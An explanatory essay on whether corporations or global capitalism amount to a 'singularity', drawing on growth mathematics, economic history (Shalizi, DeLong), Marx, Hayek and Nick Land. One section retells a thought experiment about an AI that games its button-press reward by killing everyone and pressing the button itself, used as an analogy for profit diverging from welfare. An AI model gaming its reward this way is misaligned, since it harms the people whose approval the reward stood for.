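# The corporate singularity: whether the expansion of global capitalism counts as a singularity

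## What "corporate singularity" means

A corporate singularity is a hypothesised process in which business corporations, or the market system they form, grow beyond the point where people can predict or control them. The phrase is modelled on the technological singularity, a proposed point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict or control. Most writers on that subject expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring it about. Those who speak of a corporate singularity think companies are approaching a similar point or reached it some time ago. They disagree about what is growing beyond human control, and the phrase has three senses.

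In the ownership sense, a corporate singularity occurs when one corporation, or a handful of them, comes to own everything. Andrew Welch, who writes the newsletter *The Value Crisis*, explored this idea in 2017 and returned to it in November 2025 in *Is a Corporate Singularity Possible?*. Welch argues that land and fuel have physical limits, but a sum of money is only a number and can grow without limit. On this account, a corporation has a built-in compulsion to accumulate money, does not die of old age, and can merge with its rivals or buy them. Welch therefore asks whether anything rules out an end state in which "a single corporation holds legal title to every asset on earth". In a milder version, ten corporations or fewer control more than half of the world's assets. Welch offers both as thought experiments, not forecasts. "Singularity" is an odd name for this outcome, because a share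 of the world's assets cannot rise above 100 percent.

The single-firm sense appears in a footnote to the same essay. Welch reports there that a few writers use the phrase for the moment when a corporation seems to become a thinking, acting entity that pursues profit unconstrained by human morals. "Singular" here means something close to single-minded. This sense doesn't require growth, so a fairly small company could qualify.

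In the market sense, the runaway process is the worldwide expansion of firms and markets as a whole. The statistician Cosma Shalizi gave a short version in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), which places the singularity in the long nineteenth century and counts the self-regulating market among its products. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a 2013 post on the blog Quiet Babylon, compares profit-seeking firms to a badly designed AI because their goal was close to human welfare for a long time, but never identical to it, and eventually diverged from it. The title mentions corporations, but the argument is about "a marketplace regime of firms", and writers on the subject often shift from the single company to the system in this way. The distinction matters because the two claims need different evidence. The market claim can hold even if no individual firm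 is especially powerful, clever or ruthless, and it is the version that can be tested with growth theory and long-run economic data.

### The corporation in law

A corporation is a legal person, separate from its founders, employees and shareholders. In *Foundations of Corporate Law*, John Armour, Henry Hansmann and colleagues identify five features of corporations that recur across Europe, the United States and Japan. The first is legal personality. The second is limited liability, which means that shareholders can lose what they put in but do not owe the company's debts. Third, shares are transferable, so an investor can leave without the business having to close. Fourth, shareholders delegate management to a board, and fifth, the investors are in some sense the owners.

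Business Law Today's *It's the End of Corporate Law as We Know It* argues that shareholders own only their shares, so police can arrest a shareholder who walks onto the company's land without permission. Those shares carry rights, chiefly to vote for directors and to receive what remains once the company has met its other obligations. This complicates the ownership sense of corporate singularity. If one corporation held title to every asset on earth, we would still need to know who held its shares and who chose its board. If the shares were spread evenly over the world's population, the outcome might look more like common ownership than a takeover.

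Corporations also have no natural lifespan. The Delaware Code, which governs the many large American companies incorporated in that state, gives every corporation "perpetual succession" unless its founding certificate sets a limit. The corporation continues as the same legal person when its shareholders and directors change. An essay on the news site Common Dreams (2017) criticizes corporations partly on this basis, arguing that they are theoretically immortal, that no prison can hold them, and that the largest are not constrained by the laws of any one country. The point about lifespan is legally correct, but only in the sense that no end date is fixed in advance. Bankruptcy or a takeover can still end any given company.

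Welch also claims that public companies have a mandate only to grow and make more profit, which fits the statute less well. The Delaware Code allows a company to state its purpose as "any lawful act or activity". Much of the pressure toward profit comes instead from the duties that courts hold directors to, from shareholders who can vote a board out, and from competitors. These forces can be very strong, but legislatures and investors can change them, which they could not do if companies were compelled to seek profit "by definition".

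Legal personality, limited liability and perpetual succession belong to individual companies, not to the market as a whole, so they lend some support to the ownership and single-firm senses but little to the market sense. Anyone who holds that the whole system is running away needs to identify a different mechanism, most plausibly capital accumulation, which is the reinvestment of profit in machines, buildings, software and other means of producing more.

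### What "singularity" has meant

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops being well defined, often because it goes to infinity, as 1/x does at x = 0. The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to apply the word to history. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, quotes Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 account of a conversation about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to von Neumann to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

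The term's present meaning comes mostly from two later ideas. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design an even better machine, and so on, in what Good called an intelligence explosion. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. Later writers associate Vinge mainly with the idea that people cannot foresee what minds greater than their own will do, and so cannot forecast what happens once such minds exist.

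The term has since gained more meanings. Sandberg counts nine, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to the online forum LessWrong, divides them more simply into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon (Vinge's limit of prediction) and the intelligence explosion. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, notes that people have used the term inconsistently and that AI alignment researchers have largely stopped using it.

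The market sense most obviously fits accelerating change. It also fits what Sandberg calls a phase transition, a shift to a new form of organisation, which does not require anybody to be superintelligent. It may also fit the "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection raises both the rewards and the instability of a system until a crisis forces it to work differently. It fits Good's explosion only if markets can improve their own problem-solving as his machines improve their own design, which is a much stronger claim. Sandberg also distinguishes local singularities, in which one entity or a small group leaps ahead, as in the ownership sense, from global ones, in which the whole economy changes, as in the market sense.

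### Four conditions

With so many meanings in play, almost any large change could pass for a singularity. Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), looked for what the various accounts share and found two things, acceleration in some quantity and a discontinuity in human affairs. They treat the pair as necessary and sufficient for an account to count as a singularity hypothesis at all. The quantity need not be intelligence. Their examples include computing power per dollar, the density of energy flows, and the total output of goods and services. The philosopher David Thorstad (Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*) turns this into three components, and many writers silently assume a fourth. A claim of corporate singularity then has to do the following:

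1. name a quantity that is growing;
2. show that its growth accelerates;
3. show that the accelerating growth brings a discontinuity in human history;
4. show that people lose control of the process.

Popular versions of the claim often leave the quantity unnamed. World output, the stock of capital, the largest firms' share of assets and the political influence of business may well behave differently, and evidence about one does not transfer to the others. Thorstad argues against an explosion in the general intelligence of AI systems. He distinguishes this from a family of economic claims, which he regards as weaker and highly contentious but worth serious consideration, so his argument does not automatically rule out an economic explosion.

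Acceleration can be measured in absolute or relative terms. In absolute terms, a change from 1 to 2 equals a change from 2 to 3. In relative terms, it equals a change from 2 to 4, because both are doublings. Exponential growth, which is growth at a constant percentage rate, accelerates only in the absolute sense, since the amount added each year increases while the percentage stays the same. As Thorstad points out, exponential growth can also be slow. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Steady economic growth is therefore not yet evidence of a singularity in any demanding sense.

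The growth also has to last until the discontinuity arrives. Thorstad uses world population as a cautionary example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 projected that it would become infinite in 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

How large a break counts as a discontinuity is partly a matter of judgement. Eden and colleagues trace the singularity metaphor more to black holes than to mathematics. A black hole has an event horizon, a boundary that outsiders cannot see past and from which nothing returns. In a later draft definition in *The Technological Singularity*, Eden (2016) also required superintelligence, meaning intellect far beyond the human. That would exclude most market versions by definition, unless one counts the market itself as a superhuman mind. The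 2012 criteria seem fairer, since they leave it to evidence whether a market version qualifies.

Loss of control is the condition that makes a corporate singularity threatening, and popular versions of the idea are weakest on it. *The Singularity is Already Here*, an essay from around the start of 2017, identifies the singularity with "free market corporate capitalism". It describes chief executives who feel hostage to their boards, boards who feel hostage to shareholders, and shareholders who feel like one voice among thousands. One of its criteria for a singularity is that humans cannot stop or reverse it, yet the essay closes by urging readers to reverse this one, on the ground that they still have the power. If they do have that power, then by the essay's own criterion the singularity has not happened. The condition should also require more than the inability of any single person to steer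 the market, since the same is true of a language, and nobody calls English a singularity. It should require that people acting together through law, votes or organised refusal can no longer stop the process or change its direction.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The acceleration condition has an exact form. Let y be the size of whatever is growing, say the world's yearly output, and let t be time in years. Then

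dy/dt = a·y^(1+B)

The left side is the amount that y gains per year. On the right, a is a positive constant and B measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, a·y^B. (Sandberg uses the same equation with a single exponent, φ, in place of 1+B.)

When B is 0, y^B equals 1 however large y becomes. The growth rate stays at a, and growth is exponential. When B is below 0, the rate falls as y gets bigger. When B is above 0, the rate rises with size and growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling of y then multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, which is about 1.46 for B = 0.55 and exactly 2 for B = 1, and the next doubling takes correspondingly less time. The doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite stretch of years. Solving the equation gives

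y(t) = y₀ / (1 − B·g·t)^(1/B)

where y₀ is today's size and g is today's growth rate. The expression in brackets reaches zero when t = 1/(B·g), and at that date the formula sends y to infinity. This is a finite-time singularity.

Suppose growth today is 3 percent a year. The value B = 0.55 is close to one estimate from long-run economic history, and the other two values are for comparison.

| B | First doubling | Second doubling | Blow-up |
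|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 years | 23 years | never |
| 0.55 | 19 years | 13 years | after about 61 years |
| 1 | 17 years | 8 years | after about 33 years |

The date is sensitive to both inputs. With B at 0.55, lowering growth from 3 percent to 2 percent moves the date from 61 years away to 91. Hyperbolic growth is also hard to recognise early. After ten years, the B = 1 economy is 43 percent larger than at the start and the exponential one is 35 percent larger, a gap that an ordinary boom or recession could hide. After thirty years, the hyperbolic economy is ten times its original size and growing at 30 percent a year, while the exponential one is about 2.5 times its original size.

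Informal discussions often confuse exponential curves with curves that have a singularity. Welch describes singularities as manifestations of "exponential formulae", but an exponential curve is finite at every date and so has no singularity. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* illustrates this by noting that if the whole Earth suddenly turned into a ball of uranium-235, a simple exponential could describe the resulting explosion.

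No real quantity can become infinite, so the formula must stop describing the world by the blow-up date, and it would probably fail well before then. Some economists conclude that any model with a finite-time singularity is implausible and choose equations that avoid one. Sandberg thinks this goes too far, because a model can be accurate for a while without holding for all time. He cites the view that such singularities are "mathematical idealisations" which foreshadow a change of regime, much like a phase transition in physics. If B is above zero for the world economy, something must change before the blow-up date, but we cannot tell from the formula whether it will be the supply of resources, the feedback from size to growth, or the way people organise production.

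## The view that the singularity was the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution was the shift from hand work and muscle power to machines and fossil fuel, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Cosma Shalizi lists the features that people expect of a future singularity and claims that all of them appeared in that period. He identifies the singularity with "the long nineteenth century", which historians usually date from the 1770s or 1780s to the First World War, and says it was over by the close of 1918. The post is a few paragraphs long and contains no data, and Shalizi introduces the idea as a "semi-crank pet notion". Most of the evidence for it comes from economists and political scientists who have taken it up.

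### Shalizi's checklist

The first of the six items on Shalizi's list is exponential growth in technology that even geniuses failed to extrapolate. This claim has some merit. According to *1870 as the Inflection Point* (2018), a draft by the economic historian Brad DeLong, informed people in 1870 were still betting that the Industrial Revolution would not permanently change the pattern of life that farming had set.

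The second item on Shalizi's list is a disorienting transformation of human life, including ecology, mentality and social organisation. The third is the end of age-old limits of space and time. According to DeLong's *The Hinge of Human History* (2023), by 1850 the world had 20,000 miles of railway, and the United States alone had 25,000 miles of telegraph wire. The fourth is a fusion of humanity and machines. Shalizi doesn't explain this one, but factory work is the obvious example.

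The last two items matter most for a corporate singularity. The first is the creation of vast, inhuman systems for processing information and exercising control, namely the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracies, "public or private". Shalizi says these systems treat people like straw dogs, the ritual figures that worshippers in ancient China threw away after use. The second is the systems' implacable drive to expand and draw in more of the world. He settles on "drive" because "purpose" and "agenda" sound too human for systems that are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence, yet ceaselessly calculating". Corporations appear on the list only as private bureaucracies, alongside government departments.

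In *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell, who often writes with Shalizi, uses the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of prices to explain how something can calculate without being intelligent. A firm that makes car batteries doesn't need to know how lithium is mined, only what it costs. The price condenses the knowledge of thousands of people into one number, so no one person has to know it all. Bureaucratic categories also condense information when officials use them to sort complicated lives into a few standard types. Farrell argues that markets are not giant reasoning machines, because a market cannot make choices on its own behalf. This version of the singularity therefore does not depend on showing that the market is a mind.

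### Work and living standards before and after

DeLong (2013) adopted Shalizi's idea in a blog post, *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, and when he reposted it he called the years from 1776 to 1914 "the real singularity in human history". The original post starts with work. Through nearly all of history, typical people hunted, farmed, herded, spun, dug and built. In today's richest cities only a small and shrinking minority do such work, mostly by controlling machines, while others teach, nurse, entertain, manage and do research. Before 1800 an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning, so historians could treat it as background. DeLong divides the change into two stages. The first, from 1750 to 1870, opened up the possibilities, and the second, from 1870 to 2010, set the patterns in which people are likely to live.

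Average income alone is a poor measure of this change, since for most of history better technology led to more people and not to richer ones. DeLong, in *The False Calm Before Steam*, therefore uses an index of the world's technology:

H = y·√N

Here y is income per head and N is world population. The index rises with population because more people means less land and fewer resources for each, so keeping income steady as population grows requires better technology. It rises with the square root of N, rather than in full proportion, because each extra person also works.

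| Period | Growth of H per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 BC to AD 150 | 0.060% | about 1,200 years |
| 150 to 800 | 0.007% | about 9,900 years |
| 800 to 1500 | 0.056% | about 1,200 years |
| 1500 to 1770 | 0.17% | about 410 years |
| 1770 to 1870 | 0.33% | about 210 years |
| since 1870 | at least 2.1% | about 33 years |

DeLong calls these numbers guesses, and they are not fully consistent. Elsewhere in the same post he puts growth before 1870 at 0.45 percent. That would make the jump in 1870 nearly fivefold, which is still very large but smaller than the more than sixfold jump in the table.

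Rearranging the formula gives y = H/√N, so income per head grows at the growth rate of technology minus half that of population. If technology grows at 0.45 percent a year, population growth of 0.9 percent stops income per head from rising. After 1870, technology grew faster than population. DeLong, in *Slouching Tweetstorm*, estimates that H rose by a factor of 21.5 between 1870 and 2010, while population rose about sixfold. Dividing 21.5 by the square root of 6 gives an 8.8-fold increase in income per head. He adds that only "a foolhardy idiot" would commit to such a figure, because it requires adding up things that cannot properly be added.

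The wage evidence also points to a late break. In 1848 the economist John Stuart Mill doubted that all the machines yet invented had lightened anyone's daily work, and he kept the sentence in the 1871 edition. DeLong thinks Mill was right about the world as a whole. He cites estimates by Robert Allen and colleagues in which workers' real wages in Amsterdam, Milan and Beijing were substantially lower in 1870 than 150 years earlier, while London's were perhaps slightly higher. Gregory Clark's estimates for England are more optimistic, with wages in the 1860s about 50% higher than in the previous century. In a passage quoted in the Adam Smith Institute's *We did something right in the 20th century then*, DeLong calculates that a London labourer's daily pay bought about 2,500 calories of bread in 1600, 3,500 in 1800 and 5,000 in 1870. Even on the optimistic figures, a century of steam engines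 and cotton mills had made English workers moderately better off and had done little for most people elsewhere.

### How strong is the case for a break?

Of the four conditions for a singularity claim, this view best meets discontinuity. HumanProgress' *Global Income Is Rising* cites the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates that average world income was $800 in the year 1 and about $1,140 in 1800, in 2011 dollars, a rise of about 43 percent in eighteen centuries. On DeLong's figures, average world income rose by the same percentage roughly every 25 years after 1870.

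The case for acceleration is more mixed. Shalizi names technology as the growing quantity but calls its growth exponential, which means a constant percentage rate rather than an accelerating one. Growth in DeLong's index does accelerate, but mostly in one step around 1870, and the rate then stays near 2 percent for 140 years. He ends the period in 2010 because the North Atlantic economies failed to return to their earlier pace after the 2008 recession. This pattern looks more like a phase transition than a curve heading for infinity, although some researchers who have fitted curves to longer records of population and output see a single accelerating process.

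If the Industrial Revolution was a phase transition, it may have been one of several. Readers made this objection within hours of Patrick Nielsen Hayden (2010) reproducing Shalizi's post in *Awaiting the owl*. They proposed speech, farming, writing, printing and the city-states of Sumer as rival singularities, and one suggested that industry seems bigger only because it is closer to us. DeLong's index gives a partial answer, since it rose by a larger factor between 1870 and 2020 than between 6000 BC and 1870. But DeLong (2017), in *The Multimillennial Perspective*, concedes that farming and fire may have changed human life as thoroughly, and that language changed it more. He claims instead that the industrial period packed so much change into so little time. I think he is right to emphasize speed, because the Industrial Revolution was exceptionally fast even though it was not the only singularity.

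A post on the website of The New Atlantis objects that if people can live through a singularity without noticing, or can still debate whether it happened, it is not the event that believers are waiting for. This seems true, but it is mainly a point about the believers, since the 2012 criteria of Eden and colleagues don't require anyone to recognise a singularity at the time. The objection is stronger against anyone who equates Shalizi's singularity with Vinge's. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* points out that Vinge described four routes to a singularity, some of which keep humans inside the system, for example as users of a computer network that "wakes up". That brings Vinge somewhat closer to Shalizi, but all four routes end in superhuman intelligence, which Shalizi denies that markets and bureaucracies have.

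### The exchange in *International Studies Quarterly*

In *The global transformation* (2013), Buzan and Lawson complained that their discipline, international relations, had neglected the nineteenth century, although it had remade the international order. They traced the change to industrialisation, the building of rational states and ideologies of progress. According to a review of their 2015 book, *The Global Transformation*, they see speed as what distinguishes this transformation from others, much as DeLong does.

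Musgrave and Nexon introduced the word "singularity" in their 2013 reply to Buzan and Lawson, *Singularity or Aberration*, which Shalizi lists among the responses below his post. They suggest that the nineteenth century may have been an aberration, in which Western Europe and its offshoots temporarily displaced the traditional centres of power and wealth. Or it may have been a singularity, in which industrial takeoff permanently changed how politics, culture and economics relate to one another. On either reading, they argue, we may learn less from the century about present-day politics than Buzan and Lawson suppose.

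The Industrial Revolution could have brought both a temporary period of Western dominance and a lasting change in how people live and produce. The recent growth of China and India suggests that Western dominance was temporary. But those countries regained ground by industrialising, so their rise is also evidence for the lasting change.

In a second response, *The global transformation*, Musgrave and Nexon (2016) objected that Buzan and Lawson's book has no explicit theory of change. Buzan and Lawson had written in the book that they offered no new theory of what caused the transformation, and they replied that this line had misled critics into thinking the book contributed nothing to theory. The objection applies more strongly to Shalizi, who describes an "implacable drive" to expand but does not say what produces it.

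### Could it have ended in 1918?

The end date is the weakest part of Shalizi's version. A table from a 2009 book by Arnold Kling and Nick Schulz, reproduced by the charity evaluator GiveWell, puts average world output per person at $250 in 1800, $850 in 1900, $2,030 in 1950 and $8,175 in 2000. Those figures imply growth of about 1.2 percent a year in the nineteenth century and 2.8 percent in the second half of the twentieth, so the fastest growth came well after the singularity was supposedly over. The change also had not yet reached most people. In a passage quoted by Econlib, DeLong writes that at the start of the twentieth century most people still farmed for a living, could not read, and had never seen a steam engine up close.

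The 1918 date can be defended by separating a transition from the growth that follows it. The railway, the telegraph, the research laboratory, the large corporation and the modern state all existed by then, and one could treat the rest of the century as their spread. Several of Nielsen Hayden's readers also saw the First World War as the turning point of modern history, partly because so many monarchies fell. This defence is reasonable for the institutions of the leading industrial countries. It is much less convincing for "the life of humanity", which Shalizi describes as transformed in his checklist.

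In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, published in Programmable Mutter, Farrell tells readers to drop the claim about 1918 and think instead of a "Slow Singularity" that is still going on, in which mechanisation, electricity, computers and AI are successive rounds of one transformation. Shalizi now seems to agree. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) write that the singularity "began two centuries ago" and treat AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution".

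This view fits the economic record far better, but a singularity that lasts more than two hundred years and has no end date is hard to tell apart from modern history in general. It is also not obvious what evidence could count against it. Its defenders could make the claim testable by saying what a finished transformation would look like, such as a world in which almost nobody lives as pre-industrial farmers did. DeLong's 2013 post estimated that a quarter or more of people still lived much like that.

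### Did people lose control?

Farrell argues that markets and bureaucracies allow millions of strangers to cooperate, but also subject people to systems too complex for any individual to understand or control. People notice this when they lose a job because of a distant economic change or get caught in an official procedure that makes no sense. He also thinks we depend on these systems so heavily that we cannot imagine getting rid of them.

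This shows that people depend on these systems and don't understand them, but not that they have lost collective control, as the fourth condition requires. That loss is difficult to show because Farrell's list of the vast impersonal systems of modern life includes democracy, which he also describes as the means by which citizens organise against things they dislike. If democracy serves that purpose even moderately well, the other systems are not beyond collective control. The social theorist Karl Polanyi argued that societies did push back against the market, often with great force. A defender could answer that governments have adjusted industrial society but never left it. That would be a loss of control only if they couldn't leave, and perhaps few of their citizens wanted to.

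### Did it need capitalism?

Shalizi's singularity involves bureaucracy as much as the market, and Buzan and Lawson's transformation includes the state as one of its three strands. A sceptic could go further and argue that coal and science caused industrialisation, and that capitalism merely accompanied it. They could cite the Soviet Union, which industrialised rapidly under central planning, though with much technology from capitalist countries.

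DeLong's account gives defenders of a corporate reading their best reply. Markets had existed for thousands of years before 1870, he observes, and had mostly supplied luxuries to the rich and conveniences to a small middle class. Coal was not enough either, because the first industrial economy depended on extremely cheap coal, which was running short by 1870. Around that date, full globalisation, the industrial research laboratory and the modern corporation arrived together. Earlier inventors, such as Richard Arkwright in textiles, had each worked in one narrow line of business. The laboratories made invention routine, and corporations put the results to use around the world. Without these three changes, DeLong thinks, the world might now have five billion people with roughly the technology of 1895, most of them still close to subsistence.

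That makes the corporation more important than the market in general, but it fits poorly with the idea of an implacable drive. DeLong cites the business historian Alfred Chandler, who argued that the modern corporation and its laboratories owed much to accidents of American history after the Civil War, and that nothing similar developed in Britain or France. DeLong adds Germany as a second country where they did develop. If they are right, the decisive step was a rare event that might not have happened. The argument also does not show that only profit-seeking firms could have organised research on this scale, since universities and governments have done so too.

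The argument is also about research and organisation, and capital accumulation has little role in it. DeLong reckons that the world's capital stock has stayed close to three years' output since shortly after the invention of agriculture, and he does not think changes in that ratio have mattered much to long-term growth. But a constant ratio means that capital grew as fast as output, and we cannot tell from the ratio alone which drove the other.

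## The view that capital is itself a runaway process

Shalizi wrote of an implacable drive to expand but did not say what produces it. Karl Marx had proposed a cause of such a drive in *Capital* (1867), and several of the writers who call capitalism a singularity build on his proposal. They think the system of investment as a whole has escaped human control. Individual firms come and go within it and have little choice about what they do.

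### Why firms reinvest

Marx began with two ways of using money. A weaver who sells cloth and spends the proceeds on bread goes from commodity to money to commodity, or C–M–C. This sequence has a natural end, because the weaver eats the bread. An investor starts with money, buys commodities and sells them for more money:

M–C–M′, where M′ = M + ΔM

M is the sum invested and ΔM is the profit. Since the investor begins and ends with money, the only reason to invest is the increase, and no amount counts as enough. If £100 becomes £110, the £110 can be invested in the same way. In manufacturing, C stands for materials, machines and workers' time, and production takes place between purchase and sale. Marx held that ΔM comes from workers, who produce more value than they receive in wages. Most economists now reject this theory of value, but the circuit requires only that investors can make a profit,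 whatever its source.

So far, an owner could stop at any time and spend the £10. Marx thought that competition takes this choice away. Suppose several mills make the same cloth at a cost of £90 a bale and sell it for £100. One owner spends last year's profit on better looms, which cut the cost to £75. That owner can charge £85, still earn £10 a bale, and take customers from the other mills, which would lose £5 a bale at that price. Their owners can buy the new looms, borrow the money to buy them, or sell at a loss until they go bankrupt. An owner who spent last year's profit on a house is the least able to buy the looms, and one who borrows will need future profits to repay the lender. Once all the surviving mills have the looms, the price settles nearer the new cost and the first owner's advantage is gone. Then somebody finds another improvement, and the process repeats.

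Whether the owners are greedy, generous or bored with making cloth affects who still owns a mill in ten years, but it has much less effect on how much the mills invest.

This pressure is only as strong as the competition. A firm with a patent, a local monopoly or very loyal customers can let its owners spend the profit for years. Large listed companies also return much of their profit to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. Many shareholders reinvest that money in other firms, but nothing forces them to.

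Firms can also be forced to invest without total capital growing. If people want no more cloth than before, new looms replace old ones and some mills close. Even when total capital grows, reinvestment at a constant rate of return produces only exponential growth. Marx expected less than that, because he thought the rate of profit would tend to fall as machines replaced workers, whom he considered the source of profit. He explains well why the process is hard to stop, but his theory suggests that it slows down rather than accelerating toward a singularity.

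### Hayek on prices

Hayek's account of prices, which Farrell borrows, addresses how millions of separate investments fit together, which the circuit does not explain. Hayek set it out in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), and the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli quotes the paper's main claims in a 2016 essay for the art journal e-flux. Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular times and places, such as a machine standing idle or a ship about to sail half empty, and cannot enter the statistics that a central planner would rely on. Prices get around this difficulty, as they do for Farrell's battery maker. Hayek compared them to a telecommunications system in which each producer watches a few pointers, as an engineer watches dials.

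Marx and Hayek together describe a system that has no stopping point and adapts to obstacles without anyone directing it. Its prices reflect wants in proportion to the money behind them, so a market can process information extremely well and still fail to respond to the hunger of someone with no money.

Hayek thought this coordination was one of humanity's great achievements. In *Capital as Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the literary scholar Gerry Canavan finds it paradoxical that Hayek warned against letting a single intellect impose its pattern on society, yet admired the market for producing results that no participant can fully understand. Canavan concludes that the market is itself a kind of totalitarianism, which Hayek happened to consider benign. "Totalitarianism" seems too strong, since people who dislike one employer or supplier can often find another. But Canavan is right that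 they can't so easily opt out of the combined result of everyone's choices.

Hayek's price mechanism mostly counts against the view that capital is a runaway process. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, buyers use less, miners dig more, and the shortage eases. This is negative feedback, in which a change sets off reactions that counteract it. Prices can also amplify a change, as when rising house prices attract buyers who expect further rises, but Hayek's case for the market depends on negative feedback.

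### Land on capitalism and artificial intelligence

The British philosopher Nick Land built a theory on positive feedback, in which a change sets off more of the same change. In his 1994 text "Meltdown", Land announced that a "technocapital singularity" had captured the Earth (opening reproduced in Hickman 2014, *Technocapitalism*). He dates its start to the Renaissance, when rational calculation and ocean navigation combined with expanding trade. In his account, technical and economic change then sped each other up and broke down the social order, until markets began "to manufacture intelligence" and governments struggled to gain control. According to Epoch Magazine, Land accepts that trade, empire, labour, finance and law are real, but increasingly treats them as surface effects of this feedback loop.

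Land put the idea more plainly in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017). In a passage reproduced on the website Neon Vagabond, he contrasts negative feedback with a self-reinforcing tendency to escape, for which his main example is commerce and industry. Sales pay for machines, machines make cheaper goods, and cheaper goods attract more buyers. As machines also take over calculation and design, the loop depends less and less on people. Land thinks capitalism has always been a process of building intelligence, with human beings as its temporary hosts, so on his view AI is more than just another product of capitalism.

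But positive feedback doesn't always run away. If an extra £1 of output leads to another 50p, which leads to another 25p, and so on, the total comes to £2 and the growth stops. Growth runs away only if the rounds don't shrink in this way. Land offers no measurements to show which case applies, and his style makes it hard to say what would count as evidence against him.

He also plays down half of what his sources argued. The French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari used the word "deterritorialization" for the way capitalism dissolves old ties and customs. But as Shaviro (2015) points out in *No Speed Limit*, they argued that capitalism also keeps imposing new constraints. Property law, patents and central banks are plausible examples. Investors depend on all of these, so a capitalism that dissolved every social order would soon destroy the conditions for making a profit.

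A columnist in Spike Art Magazine thinks Land's scenario has in some sense arrived, but as a gradual loss of labour protection and human intellect. This version is easier to believe than "Meltdown", mainly because it leaves out the sudden break that would make the process a singularity.

### *Accelerando* as a picture of capital

Steven Shaviro, a cultural theorist, made a related claim from the left in "The Singularity Is Here" (2009). The essay is a reading of *Accelerando*, a 2005 novel by Charles Stross, who elsewhere describes existing corporations as slow AIs. In Canavan's summary of the plot, corporations are at first only complex procedures for allocating resources. Contact with aliens then releases a self-replicating virus that makes them sentient. They trade financial products that no human can understand, crash the planetary economy and consume the Earth, while the remaining humans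 flee to the outskirts of the solar system.

Enthusiasts such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil expect a singularity to bring abundance for everyone without any change in who owns what. According to a review in Strange Horizons, Shaviro calls that hope "a fantasy of finance capital". Shaviro reads Stross's novel as showing what might happen if property and profit survived the transition and people became irrelevant to both. He goes further and claims that capital has already broken free of the restraints that governments and mass employers placed on it in the mid-twentieth century, and that the singularity is therefore already here.

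Canavan also observes that the economy in Stross's novel still works as Hayek described, with prices coordinating many separate agents, but the agents are now financial algorithms. The price mechanism does not require buyers and sellers to be human. An economy could in principle go on allocating resources efficiently among machines after it had stopped serving people, and prices would not show that anything had gone wrong.

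The evidence that this has already happened is much weaker. Canavan points to "flash crashes", in which trading programs have driven markets down within minutes. In the best-known case, in May 2010, American share prices recovered most of their losses within the hour, and regulators then introduced new automatic halts in trading. The crash was alarming, but the response was a fairly ordinary exercise of control. The financial crisis of 2008 is harder to interpret. Shaviro notes in *No Speed Limit* that the American government rescued the big banks, which then went back to the practices that had caused the collapse. The rescue shows that finance could not survive without the state, but also that the state, despite its enormous leverage, chose, or felt obliged, to restore the system more or less as it was.

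### When profit parts from human good

*The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* gives a simpler account that involves no aliens and little theory. It starts with a thought experiment about an AI that wants button presses, which people give it for correct answers. The AI behaves well as long as good answers are the best way to get button presses. Once it is powerful enough, it finds it can get more by killing everyone and pressing the button itself. In this account, the pursuit of profit likewise served people for a long time, until capitalism had "gone feral" and could reshape the planet to suit itself.

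Marx's circuit helps to explain how this could happen. Investors seek M′, and what they sell is only a means to it. Profit and welfare rise together when selling useful goods is the most profitable option, but if lobbying, pollution or addictive products pay better, competition pushes firms towards them, including firms whose managers would rather avoid them.

The weak point of the story is its timing. The essay itself warns that its claim about past benefits is likely to fail under scrutiny because of the histories of racism, sexism and colonialism. Slave plantations were profitable long before any recent split between profit and human good, so for a great many people the two diverged from the start. It would be more defensible to say that the gap was always there and that firms have become better at exploiting it. That claim requires evidence that firms have gained power relative to the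 governments and publics that restrain them, and the essay's only evidence is a widely shared feeling that money has corrupted American politics.

Philosophers have warned that people might one day build a superintelligent machine that threatens humanity's existence. Dominic Leggett's *Feeding the Beast* (2021) argues that corporate capitalism may already be such a machine. On this view, the threat comes from capitalism itself, so making computers safe would not remove it.

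### Whether to welcome it

Land, Shaviro and Leggett could agree on much of the description and still disagree completely about what to do. Land supports the process. In *Nick Land the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona reports Land's contempt for egalitarianism and for "the Cathedral", his name for the universities, media, charities and bureaucracies he accuses of obstructing the acceleration. This hostility is hard to reconcile with his theory, because if those institutions can obstruct the process, people have not yet lost control of it, and if they can't, he has little reason to complain about them.

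Shaviro also thinks nobody can go back to a smaller and slower economy, but he wants to go forward in order to get out of capitalism. He follows Marx, who admired capitalism's productive power, hated the misery that came with it, and expected its property system to eventually obstruct further progress and bring on a revolution. Shaviro concedes that waiting for this has failed, and that seizing power to force it led to Stalinism. He also describes a much less dramatic present than Land does, in which firms constantly launch new products while the social order stays the same, and crises that should end the system help to renew it.

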